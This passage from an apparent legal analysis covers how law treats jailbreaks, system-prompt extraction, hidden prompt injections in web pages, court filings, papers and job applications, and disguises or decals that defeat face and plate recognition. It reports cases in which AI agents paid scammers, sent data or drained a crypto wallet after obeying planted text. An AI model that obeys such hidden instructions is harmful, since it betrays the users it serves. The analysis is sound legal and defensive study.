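Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms. That month Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to the complaint, the group used stolen keys, the codes that identify paying customers, to reach Microsoft's AI image service, then bypassed its safeguards and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

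The hacking claim depends on the keys rather than the jailbreaking. Microsoft argues that its computers are not open to the public, that customers have to identify themselves, and that the defendants got in as someone else. Albert and colleagues consider liability clearest in this situation. Microsoft challenges the bypassing of its content filters mainly in a separate claim, under the copyright law on circumventing digital locks. It could therefore win on the hacking claim without the court deciding whether jailbreaking is hacking when a customer like Owen uses his own account.

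Microsoft sued four unnamed users who allegedly made abusive images. It also sued three others who allegedly used the stolen access but do not appear to have made anything that Microsoft's terms prohibit. Suing those three makes much more sense if the wrong is using stolen access than if it is making abusive images.

The court granted a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam and said the company was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad.

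A second dispute concerns trade secrets. In June 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued Doximity, an online network for doctors, in Massachusetts. It alleges that Doximity used crafted prompts to extract trade secrets from OpenEvidence's system. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, explain that a system prompt can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A competitor may work out a secret by studying a product it obtained lawfully (reverse engineering), but may not use "improper means" such as deception.

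In September 2026, Bush and Gray noted that no court had definitively decided which of these describes extraction by prompt. They expect courts to call it improper, because the user deceives the system into disclosing what its makers designed it to withhold. Doximity would presumably argue that asking a product questions is the ordinary way to study it, and that a secret a chatbot will disclose to a customer was not well protected. Technique matters in trade secret law, but only when there is a secret to lose, so Owen's limerick would not give OpenEvidence or anyone else grounds to sue.

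Only one of these disputes has led to a criminal conviction. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced the two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app built on someone else's language model, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that they had written system prompts to get round the model's ethical constraints. The court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit, not of getting round the constraints. It used the prompts, which expressly allowed sexual content, as evidence that they had wanted the app to produce such material.

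The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and took in more than 3.6 million yuan in fees. Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The developers appealed. Their lawyers argued that they had only wanted livelier conversations and that the underlying model tended to give explicit replies anyway. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on how far the altered prompts had caused the obscene output.

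Experts could help to measure the effect of the altered prompts by running the same conversations with those prompts and with neutral ones. If 29% of the replies were obscene with the altered prompts and 27% with the neutral ones, the altered prompts would have made little difference. If only 2% were obscene with the neutral prompts, the altered prompts would explain nearly all of the obscene replies. Even the first result might not clear the developers, because people who keep selling a product they know generates obscene material can be responsible for that material even if they didn't make it worse.

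### What does the answer add?

When someone blames a jailbreak for harm, the question is again whether the jailbreak caused it. If Owen deletes Tuesday's program without running it, nobody is worse off, except perhaps a developer that spends money investigating. If he runs it against a hospital, he has committed serious crimes whether he wrote the program, bought it or got it from a chatbot. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks driven by AI agents in which intruders used compromised accounts to explore Microsoft customers' cloud systems, obtain credentials and delete resources. Existing law covers such intrusions regardless of how the attackers got an AI to help.

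It is harder to prove that the jailbreak caused the attack when Owen passes the program on, or when the chatbot tells him something he could have found elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people with his skills try to build such a program. With a search engine alone, 50 succeed, and with a jailbroken chatbot, the same 50 and another 30 do. Those 30 extra attackers are a serious matter, but if the police catch one of the 80, the chance that he needed the chatbot is only 30 in 80, or 37.5%. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the attack would not have happened without the jailbreak would lose against any of the 80.

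A harm rule can therefore fail in every case even though jailbreaks do harm overall. A danger rule could account for the 30 extra attackers, but it would need a reliable estimate of that number for each kind of request (zero for a limerick, for example). The estimates would also change as models improved and as the same information spread elsewhere.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with sexual images of real people. The picture did not exist until the user made it, and it wrongs the person it depicts even if nobody commits a further crime with it. Kilovaty groups deepfake pornography with malicious code because both are dangerous or illegal outputs, but they call for different rules. A legislature can forbid making the picture, but malicious code is harmful only if somebody uses it, so a rule against obtaining it should depend on what the user wanted it for.

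Suppose Owen never attacks anyone but publishes the wording that worked. American law is fairly protective of people who supply something that others misuse. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that a helper is generally guilty only if he intended the crime to succeed, not if he merely knew about it. It compares two prosecutions. The managers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, had edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on rewriting them, and the prosecution led to several convictions through jury verdicts and guilty pleas. FedEx had shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but had treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

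By that standard, a researcher who publishes a jailbreak in a paper about model safety is closer to FedEx, even if she knows that some readers will misuse it. Someone who sells subscriptions to a tool that gets around the same restriction, and teaches customers to make sexual images of celebrities with it, is closer to Backpage.

Much misuse involves no jailbreak. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. A model that helps office workers write to their colleagues will also write that email for a thief, who doesn't have to get around a refusal. People can also download a model, remove its restrictions and run it on their own computers, where they don't have to bypass a company's controls. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without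 their consent. Under Kilovaty's theory, Owen's limerick counts as hacking, but making such images with a modified model on one's own computer does not.

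## What if the instruction is hidden in something an AI will read?

Marta owns a bakery and uses an AI assistant that can browse the web, read her email and pay with her card. She asks it to find a cheaper flour supplier. It opens a page belonging to Felix, who has hidden a sentence there in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to send him the user's latest invoices. The assistant sends them. Unlike Owen, who had to word his request cleverly to jailbreak a chatbot, Marta made an ordinary request, and a stranger's text changed what her assistant did.

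### Why the assistant follows a stranger

Before the model writes anything, the software around it combines the developer's instructions, Marta's request and whatever the assistant has found so far, including Felix's page, into one long text. The model works out what to do next from all of this text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give a user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model still has to interpret those marks, and a well-written sentence on the page can outweigh them.

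Database engineers largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, by sending commands separately from data, so the database never runs what a visitor types. Language models have no reliable equivalent, partly because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If Marta says "deal with the email from my accountant", the assistant should probably do what the email asks. Whether a sentence in the email counts as an instruction depends on what Marta would want, and the assistant has to guess that.

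White lettering hides the instruction only from people. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* ("When the petition becomes a trap") that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF or Word file and largely ignore their colour and size. Anyone can see the hidden text by copying the page into a plain text editor. Sagin also suggests telling the model at the outset to treat a document as material for analysis and never as instructions. That helps, but it only adds a sentence to the text the model reads, and Felix can write another to counter it.

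Models differ in how well they resist hidden instructions. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to make a payment, and tested 26 models on those sites using an agent that could spend money. According to SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, four of the models paid. Two others didn't pay but mistook a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site for the real one, so a model that resists one trick may still be fooled by another.

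### A theft without a break-in

Felix published a page on his own website, and Marta's assistant, which had her permission to read her email, opened it. Cornell Policy Review argues that, under the *Van Buren* test, nobody has bypassed a restriction on access. Felix accessed nothing, the assistant stayed within its permissions, and software cannot have the intention that the American statute requires.

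As with jailbreaks, it is unclear under the statute's damage offence whether plain English counts as a "command" and whether disclosing information counts as damage. The essay adds that a court might decide Felix did not cause a transmission to Marta's computer, because the assistant's own decision came in between. Prosecutors would have a better case if Felix had told the assistant to delete Marta's backups, as some hidden instructions found on real websites do.

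Cornell Policy Review proposes changing the definition of exceeding authorised access to cover cases in which someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. That would cover Felix, but it would also cover much less serious conduct, such as hiding text that only made Marta's assistant answer in rhyme. If his text persuaded her assistant to recommend his flour, a court would have to decide whether he had misled it or advertised to it. The Review also proposes that companies which deploy AI agents should owe a duty to protect users, but that would not settle whether Felix is guilty.

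The gap may also be narrower than the essay suggests. Federal law already treats a person who wilfully causes an act as if he had done it himself, if doing it directly would have been a crime. Felix would have committed a crime by opening Marta's mailbox and copying the invoices. A prosecutor could argue that he caused her assistant to do the same thing, and the assistant's lack of intent would then not matter. This argument wouldn't apply to the rhymes, because it isn't illegal to answer in rhyme. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act fits Felix's conduct even better, because he made her assistant act in order to get data he had no right to see.

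When someone uses a hidden instruction to take money, prosecutors can use older laws, because the core of theft is taking property without the owner's consent, whatever the method. In May 2026, somebody posted a message in Morse code on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer three billion tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Unlike invisible text in a document, the message could be seen by anyone on X, though few could have read it.

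Fraud is less straightforward, because an order to transfer tokens is neither true nor false. A prosecutor relying on a false representation would have to find an implied one, for example that the sender had the right to give the order. The payment pages Zscaler found don't raise this problem, because they described the payment as a routine step in getting access to some software. They also showed the same payment options to human visitors, so they would be an ordinary scam even if no AI agent ever opened them.

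### White text in court

404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports on Matthew Elliott, who was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer. After a clerk refused his request to have the company declared in default, he filed another motion on 24 July 2026. It included instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

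Judge Walter Spader was reading the file on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), on 31 July the judge warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing. Elliott then hid a nonsensical joke in another filing. On the morning of the hearing, he hid a greeting saying he hoped nobody could see it. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI as a dutiful citizen, and that the later messages were jokes.

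Spader didn't believe the story about the audit. On 6 August he took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper at the clerk's office. Elliott's lawsuit continues. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. But Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's view that "the wrong lies in the attempt".

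Spader found no American precedent, but he cited a Brazilian decision, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. In *Barros*, two lawyers had filed a worker's claim for about R$842,500 with a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará. The claim contained white text instructing any AI to contest it superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other command it received. That last phrase was aimed at the kind of precaution Sagin recommends. The court's AI flagged the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

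On 12 May 2026 the court fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250 ($16,000), and reported them to the bar. The defendant had never answered the claim, so no AI could have written him a weak defence. Sagin quotes the court as replying that the offence was "formal", meaning complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document. In criminal law theory this is a conduct offence, though the court was imposing a procedural penalty, not convicting anyone of a crime.

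A labour appeal court in Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, dealt with a cruder attempt a few weeks later. An appeal contained an instruction, in white text below the lawyer's signature, to grant every request in it. The court's AI tool, Galileu, reported "anomalous imperative behaviour", and staff found the instruction by pasting the page into Word. The judges ignored it and decided the appeal on the evidence. They awarded the worker overtime that the lower court had refused him, and fined his lawyer 10% of the claim plus R$30,000. The judge who led the case wanted to fine the worker too, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had taken no part in the trick.

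Penalties for the same trick have varied widely. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer. In July the state's bar association suspended two lawyers while it investigated them, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026). Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, fined another lawyer only R$5,000, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

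### Why the courts did not wait for an effect

The courts could punish these attempts because everyone involved already owed the court a duty of honesty. Elliott isn't a lawyer, but Connecticut's rules treat every filing as the filer's certificate of good faith. Brazil's code of civil procedure requires good faith from everyone who takes part in a case. Hiding a message from the judge and the other side is itself a breach of that duty. Spader compared it to a private word with the judge, which is improper even if the judge ignores it. He also pointed out that Elliott could have said whatever he liked about AI in visible text.

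Connecticut had recently adopted rules on AI, but they covered only a model's output, such as invented citations, and not what a litigant puts into it. The older duty did cover that input, and applying it didn't require deciding whether a sentence is code or who accessed which computer.

An effect would also be very hard to prove. A hidden instruction might make a summary slightly more favorable to one side, and the judge who read it would see nothing wrong. To show that the instruction had changed a ruling, the other side would need to know which tool the judge used, what it produced and how far the judge relied on it. A rule that required harm would therefore give courts the least protection when judges use AI heavily.

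The lack of harm still influenced the penalty. In *Barros* the court could have set the fine at 20% but chose 10%, and Sagin lists the absence of actual prejudice among its reasons. Spader chose the narrowest measure he thought would work. This is close to Robinson's scheme, in which results mainly affect the grade of the offence.

American patent law combines the two approaches in another way. Bush and Gray explain that anyone who submits a paper to the patent office certifies that it is honest, and the office can strike the paper or end the proceeding if the certification is false. Applicants also owe a duty of candour. But a court will declare a patent unenforceable for deceit only if the applicant meant to deceive and the office would not otherwise have granted it. If an applicant hid an instruction to the examiner's search tool, the office could end the application without proof that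 the instruction had any effect, but a court would need that proof to declare a granted patent unenforceable.

The court came close to punishing Elliott for the technique alone. His greeting and joke didn't tell an AI to do anything, but they still counted against him. Alston Privacy reads the decision as treating hidden messages to a court as improper whatever they contain. That is reasonable in a courtroom, because a litigant has no legitimate need to include words that neither the judge nor the opponent can see. But a court should still ask whether the filer knew about the text, because a lawyer who reuses a colleague's document could file a hidden instruction without realising it. Sagin tells law firms to be careful with templates.

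### Reviewers and recruiters

Scientists have used the same trick. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden prompts in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, including instructions to give only positive reviews. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI.

This excuse, like Elliott's talk of an audit, is easy to test against the wording. Someone who only wants to find out whether a chatbot wrote a review can tell it to include an unusual phrase. A demand for praise also exposes a reviewer who obeys it, but it gets the author a better review too. Hidden text is often clearer evidence of purpose than a pattern on a stop sign, because its author wrote down what the machine should do.

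The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning drew this distinction in 2025. They called hidden requests for favourable reviews misconduct, even though reviewers weren't allowed to use chatbots to write reviews, and compared them to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take it. They accepted hidden prompts meant to detect chatbot reviews. In 2026 they used such prompts themselves, hiding instructions in the submitted papers for a model to include particular phrases in its review. They then rejected almost 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI.

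CIJMG (2026), a technical note from a research centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, describes hidden prompts as inherently deliberate and as a form of procedural fraud. The conference's trap was deliberate, but it was not fraud, because the organisers used it to check whether reviewers were keeping their word.

Job applications are harder to judge. Alston Privacy says applicants routinely hide commands telling recruitment software to advance them regardless of their qualifications. Others use hidden text to claim skills they don't have, which would be a lie even if the text were visible. But suppose an applicant has every skill the employer requires, and copies the employer's list in hidden white text because she fears the software will miss a synonym. She has told the employer nothing false. This may still be unfair to applicants who followed the rules, and the employer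 can reject her for it. Imprisoning her would be excessive, particularly if the software was wrongly rejecting people like her.

### When the author owes the reader nothing

Felix hasn't signed a certificate or promised Marta anything. Bush and Gray note that people outside the legal profession aren't bound by lawyers' rules, but may face claims for fraud, theft of trade secrets, unfair competition or unauthorised access. Each of these claims requires more than a hidden sentence.

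The report's model rules give the following results for texts that somebody might hide from human readers. The results leave out the danger rule because none of these texts puts anyone at risk of injury.

| What the hidden text tells an AI | Technique rule | Harm rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the author for nothing | Guilty | Guilty if an AI pays | Guilty |
| Send the author the user's invoices | Guilty | Guilty if a loss follows | Guilty if he wants them for fraud |
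| Side with the author in a lawsuit | Guilty | Guilty if the opponent loses money by it | Guilty if a court treats it as fraud |
| Put an odd phrase in a review | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Answer in rhyme | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The table also shows a weakness in the purpose rule as drafted. If Felix wants the invoices only to learn what his competitors charge, he may not intend to steal or defraud in the legal sense. A legislature that wants to protect privacy would have to add obtaining confidential information to the list of forbidden purposes.

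Part of the courts' reasoning does apply to strangers. The courts were right that an attempt can be wrongful even if it fails, and the owner of a payment page is just as much to blame when the visiting agent is one of the 22 that didn't pay. But they could treat concealment as a wrong in itself only because litigants owe each other openness, which a website owner doesn't owe to every program that visits. A novelist may want to hide a line on his website asking AI tools not to summarise his book, and a teacher may hide an odd phrase in an essay question to find out who pasted it into a chatbot. Scanned documents often carry a hidden layer of text so that people can search them or have them read aloud.

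Brazil may soon have to choose, because the Bahia court asked the federal police to investigate the lawyer for breaking into a computer device or for procedural fraud. Neither offence is an easy fit. The first is difficult to apply because he sent a document to a court that had to accept it. Procedural fraud, as Sagin quotes it, means artificially changing the state of a place, a thing or a person during a case to mislead a judge or an expert. A prosecutor could argue that the lawyer meant to mislead the judges through their software. The instruction in *Barros* fits this offence less well, because its wording suits the AI of an opposing lawyer, who is neither a judge nor an expert.

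In June 2026, Senator Eduardo Girão introduced a bill to make fraudulent manipulation of an AI system a crime, which would apply when the act isn't a more serious crime. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2991, de 2026* (2026) lists the bill as awaiting its first referral on 10 June. Much would depend on how courts read "fraudulent". If it means seeking an unlawful advantage, the crime would cover Felix's invoices but not the rhymes. If hiding the text is enough, everyone who publishes a web page would have to be as candid with any software that happens to read it as a litigant must be with a judge.

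## Who may hide from a camera that recognises faces or number plates?

Most people who walk past a face recognition camera have not promised its operator anything. Drivers are different, because number plates exist to identify cars. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to interfere with a camera's ability to record a plate, and in 2026 Britain made it a crime to hide one's identity near certain protests. Both laws mainly concern covering a plate or face, which also defeats recognition software more reliably than most inventions designed to do so.

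### What works against the cameras

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked six product designers to think of things a person could wear to get past face recognition. Without being told how the software works, the designers came up with 120 ideas in two hours. The researchers tested 50 of the ideas on themselves, and 19 defeated every combination of camera and software they used.

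They developed seven disguises from these. Three were snoods, tubes of thin printed fabric that pull up over the whole face. The others were a pair of safety goggles, two hats that shine light on the wearer's face and a pair of glasses that shines light at the camera. Then 39 volunteers walked towards a camera placed like one at a passport gate, first with bare faces and then in each disguise. The software compared the camera's images with one good photograph of each volunteer. The table shows how many of the 22 white volunteers, the largest group, the software identified correctly.

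| | 2023 test, 39 faces on file | 2024 test, 39 faces on file | 2024 test, about 3,000 faces on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with a ring of white lights | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Glasses with lights | 59% | 55% | 57% |

The first column gives the best of 54 software configurations for each disguise, so any single system would probably have done worse. The other columns show one newer configuration on the same recordings. It regained much of the accuracy lost to snoods, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers added 3,000 strangers' faces to the files. The few features still visible were apparently enough to tell 39 people apart, but not thousands. British police have tested watchlists of 1,000 and 10,000 people, so the last column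 is probably the most realistic.

The software relied mainly on the eyes and the bridge of the nose. In the laboratory, masks that left these visible did not prevent recognition, and neither did most makeup. An ordinary covering therefore works only if it hides that part of the face. The study included goggles because a researcher wearing a dusty pair could not unlock a phone.

The gadgets were less dependable. With about 3,000 faces on file, the software still identified 75% of the black volunteers in the hat, whose white lights made their features easier to see. It identified 12% of them in the snood with lines. There were eight black volunteers, so one person changes these figures by more than twelve points. Commercial systems might also do better than the free software in the study, which the researchers chose to keep the recordings on their own computers.

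Another weakness of patterned clothing is that it may fool one system but not another. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a tester walked in front of a popular home security camera in garments from several makers. Everything from AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo kept the camera from reporting a person, but the garments failed against a program that looks for human poses. Glasses designed to interfere with infrared light stopped the tester's iPhone from recognising her face, but the security camera still reported a person. The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026), he points out that even a garment that passes a serious test may fail after the next software update.

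A mathematically tuned pattern exploits a network's particular weights, as in the ten-number classifier, so changing the weights can make it fail. A snood removes some of the information the network needs, and an update can only make better use of what remains. Petrelli and colleagues didn't test tuned patterns, which have defeated particular systems in other experiments. But making one takes expertise and usually some knowledge of the target system.

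A law against "adversarial patterns" would therefore cover the most expensive garment in Mozilla's review, at $770, whether or not it works on the local cameras, but not the goggles. A law against anything that makes recognition fail would cover the goggles, but also motorcyclists, welders and people with bandaged faces. What it covered would also change with every update to the recognition software. The snood with crosses hid about half of the white volunteers in the first test and hardly any in the second, so wearing it could have stopped being a crime even though neither the law nor the snood had changed.

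### Florida protects the plate reader

Number plates are easier to regulate, because a legislature can specify what has to stay visible. Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), also known as HB 253, took effect on 1 October 2025. Its main provisions on plates are these:

- **Covering a plate.** A person must not alter a plate's appearance, or attach any material that interferes with the legibility or detectability of "any feature or detail" or with the ability to record it. Doing this knowingly is a misdemeanour, with up to 60 days in jail.
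- **Having or selling a device.** Buying or possessing a "license plate obscuring device" carries the same penalty. Making or selling one carries up to a year.
- **Using a device in a crime.** Anyone who uses such a device to help commit a crime, or to avoid detection or arrest for it, commits a felony, with up to five years in prison.

The offence of covering a number plate is a rule about technique, because it requires neither harm nor a bad motive. Covering a plate was already banned before this offence was created, but only as a traffic infraction.

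The musician and engineer Benn Jordan made a decal of small dots that leaves a number plate perfectly readable to people. Automatic plate readers, however, often fail to recognise the plate and don't log it. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* concludes that the ban appears to cover the decal, because the law protects the recording of plates as well as their legibility to people.

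A driver's lawyer could answer that the camera did record every feature, since its photographs show a legible plate, and that only the software failed to read it. That is a fair argument about the word "record", but a weaker one about "detectability". It doesn't help against the ban on altering a plate's appearance, which applies even if the software can still read the plate.

An officer or a witness can still read a plate with Jordan's decal on it. The decal prevents automatic logging. Such logging helps to find stolen cars but also records where everyone else has driven. Florida could have required only that a person be able to read the plate. Still, a rule based on technique is easier to defend for plates than for faces, because drivers must already display a plate and rarely have a good reason to hide it.

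The possession offence is harder to defend. The device must be designed or adapted to hide a plate, but its owner can be guilty without planning to use it. A researcher who buys a plate flipper to study it is as guilty as a getaway driver who keeps one in his garage. By contrast, section 149 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is not yet in force, applies to a device for stealing cars only if the circumstances raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it for that purpose. It also gives a defence to an owner who neither intended nor suspected such use.

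Florida's felony comes closest to a purpose rule, but it still depends on the technique. A bank robber who hides his plate with a mechanical flipper commits the felony as well as the robbery. If he hides it just as well with mud, he probably adds only a misdemeanour, because mud is hardly a device.

### The S in "Sunshine State"

In December 2025, police in Davie, Florida, arrested and jailed Demarquize Dawson because the plate frame on his rental car partly covered the S in the slogan "Sunshine State". The letter was still readable, according to Jalopnik's *Lawsuit Seeks To Strike Down Florida License Plate Frame Ban*. The police department later called the arrest invalid and apologised, saying the wording of the law had been vague and open to misinterpretation.

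By then the state's motor vehicle department had sent out a memo, quoted in Jacksonville Today's *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (2025). According to the memo, frames are allowed if they leave the plate number and the registration sticker visible, and the department doesn't consider the text at the bottom a "primary feature". That phrase comes from the definition of an obscuring device, but the offence of covering a plate protects "any feature or detail", and the S is surely a detail. The memo can discourage police from making such arrests, but it can't change the offence.

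Ticket Toro, a law firm, has sued in federal court to stop Florida from enforcing the law. One of its clients had received a criminal citation for driving a new car away from a dealership with a plate frame the dealer had supplied. The firm argues that the law is void for vagueness, a doctrine that requires criminal statutes to make clear to ordinary people what is forbidden and to give the police at least minimal guidelines. It also found that counties enforce the law differently, according to News4JAX's *Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges*. The court had not ruled at the time of that report and appears not to have ruled since. Governor Ron DeSantis signed another law on plate frames in 2026, as Talcott (2026) reported in *Here’s when Florida’s newest license plate law takes effect*. The new law could leave the court with less to decide.

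The vagueness argument is strongest on degree, because the 2025 law doesn't specify how much of a letter a frame may cover before it interferes with legibility. Otherwise, "any feature or detail" is fairly clear, but it covers too much, and the officers in Davie took it literally.

### Masks near a protest

Britain's new offence is also a technique rule, but it applies only at certain times and places. Section 157 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, bans anyone in a public place within a designated area from wearing or using an item that conceals their own or another person's identity. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a fine of £1,000 or both.

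A police inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours. The inspector must reasonably believe that a protest is or may be taking place, that it has involved or is likely to involve crimes, and that the designation would help to prevent or limit them. A superintendent can add another 24 hours. The police must take all reasonable steps to inform the public. If the police fail to do this, nobody commits the offence. The campaign group Liberty calls these areas "mask-free zones". The Metropolitan Police authorised the powers for events in London on 25 October, according to Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026).

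The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the offence as closing a loophole. Police could already order people in certain areas to remove a face covering, but a protester could obey, walk somewhere else and put it back on. In a House of Lords speech in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a supporter called the offence "relatively tightly drawn" and argued that groups of protesters often wear masks to embolden one another to commit crimes, knowing the police will hardly be able to identify them.

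The new offence is limited to particular times and places, but it does not require that the wearer intend to conceal their identity. Under the older law, police could seize a covering if they reasonably believed that someone was wearing it wholly or mainly for that purpose. Suppose Leila, an Iranian exile, covers her face with a scarf at a peaceful protest in London because she fears for her family in Tehran. If the police have designated the street because others may throw bottles, she is guilty, and so is a man who walks through in a rubber mask on his way to a fancy-dress party.

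The only defences are for health, religious observance and work, and the defendant has to prove them. In March 2026, a further *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* dealt with a proposal to add a defence of reasonable excuse. Its supporters mentioned people like Leila, as well as people who criticise their own religious communities and survivors of domestic abuse who need to stay out of sight. The Act contains no such defence. Parliament could have added one and made the defendant prove the excuse. That would have dealt with a possible objection from ministers, that a rioter might also claim to fear a foreign government and the police would have no way to check.

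The same Act gives a more generous defence to a protester who carries a firework. She can rely on any reasonable excuse, and once she produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt.

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, objected that these provisions target people for where they are rather than what they do (Parallel Parliament, *Committee (9th Day)*, 2026). Whetton's *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (2025) describes potential conflicts with the rights to free expression and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights.

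Opponents of mask bans often argue that the bans also serve face recognition. The offence certainly makes recognition easier, although the section doesn't mention cameras and the factsheet justifies the offence by the need to prosecute criminals. In the test with about 3,000 faces on file, the software identified 95% of the white volunteers with bare faces and 20% of those in the snood with lines. Bare faces help the police find a bottle thrower. They also help anyone else who films the crowd, including an agent of the government Leila fears, to identify people in it.

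The Act doesn't specify from whom an item must conceal a person's identity. A scarf over the mouth and chin might prevent a neighbour from recognising Leila, even though the software still can. A jumper with a pattern tuned to defeat the software might leave her recognisable to the neighbour. A court would have to decide whether the jumper "conceals" her identity when officers in the street can still recognise her. Florida's reference to recording largely avoids this question for number plates.

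Courts in Georgia have adopted a narrower test for masks. The state banned most masks in public in 1951 to curb the Ku Klux Klan. In *State v. Miller* (1990), a case against a Klansman, Georgia's Supreme Court upheld the law but limited it to cases where the wearer knows, or should know, that the mask will make people reasonably fear intimidation, threats or violence. Four years later, the court required prosecutors to prove that the wearer intended to frighten people or was reckless about doing so.

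Under that test, someone who charges at a crowd in a balaclava is guilty, but Leila and the man in the rubber mask are not. The test is less useful against a demonstrator who stands quietly in a mask until he throws a bottle, which is the case the British government wants to prevent. *Nottingham cracks down on anti-social face coverings* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the city is planning powers aimed at the intimidating use of face coverings, which is closer to Georgia's approach.

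### Hiding, or passing for someone else

Rules could also tolerate evasion but punish impersonation. During the pandemic, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. The identity company ID.me checked such claims by comparing the claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document. Jaklitsch put pictures of himself in a wig on forged driving licences, so the faces matched. Federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, which adds two years to the sentence of anyone who uses another person's identity while committing certain serious crimes.

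Jaklitsch needed no special pattern, so a law against adversarial clothing would not have covered him. An impersonator can take what belongs to someone else, as he did, or get them blamed for a crime, whereas a person who only evades a camera stops its operator from identifying them.

But software doesn't separate the two. Petrelli and colleagues use a third term, "dodging", for being recognised as any other person, and their disguises often had this effect. The software misidentified white volunteers as one bearded Indian man 55 times when their faces were bare and about 950 times when they wore disguises, though there were ten times as many recordings with disguises. A shop that relied on such a system might accuse him of someone else's theft.

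A rule that depended on whom the software identified would class people who only wanted to be left alone as impersonators. It would also fail to distinguish between the two women in the makeup example, because the same makeup causes the camera to misidentify each of them as somebody else. The test would have to be whether a person meant to pass for someone in particular. Even that would be too broad unless it also required a further wrong, since a woman might unlock her sister's phone with her sister's permission.

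So impersonation is a better test than technique, because it doesn't cover Leila's scarf, and a better test than harm, because prosecutors needn't wait until the state has paid out. But it works only if the impersonator also has an ulterior intent, such as to take what belongs to the other person or to get them blamed. That makes it a purpose rule that describes the wrong more exactly. Punishing evasion then needs some other justification, such as a driver's duty to display a plate or a robber's use of a mask to get away.

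Florida's plate law defines an obscuring device to include both a flipper that hides the plate and a switcher that replaces it with another. Possessing either is the same misdemeanour. With a switcher, though, the second plate could be a copy of a neighbour's, and the neighbour may then get the toll bills and perhaps a visit from the police.

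## What should the rule be when a misled sensor can kill someone?

When a plate reader makes a mistake, somebody can look at the photograph and cancel the bill, but a driverless car acts on its sensors' readings within a fraction of a second, usually before anyone could check them. If someone falsifies those readings and a person dies, homicide law may already apply. Deciding how to treat people who falsify them in the same way without killing anybody is harder.

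### From a false reading to a wrong move

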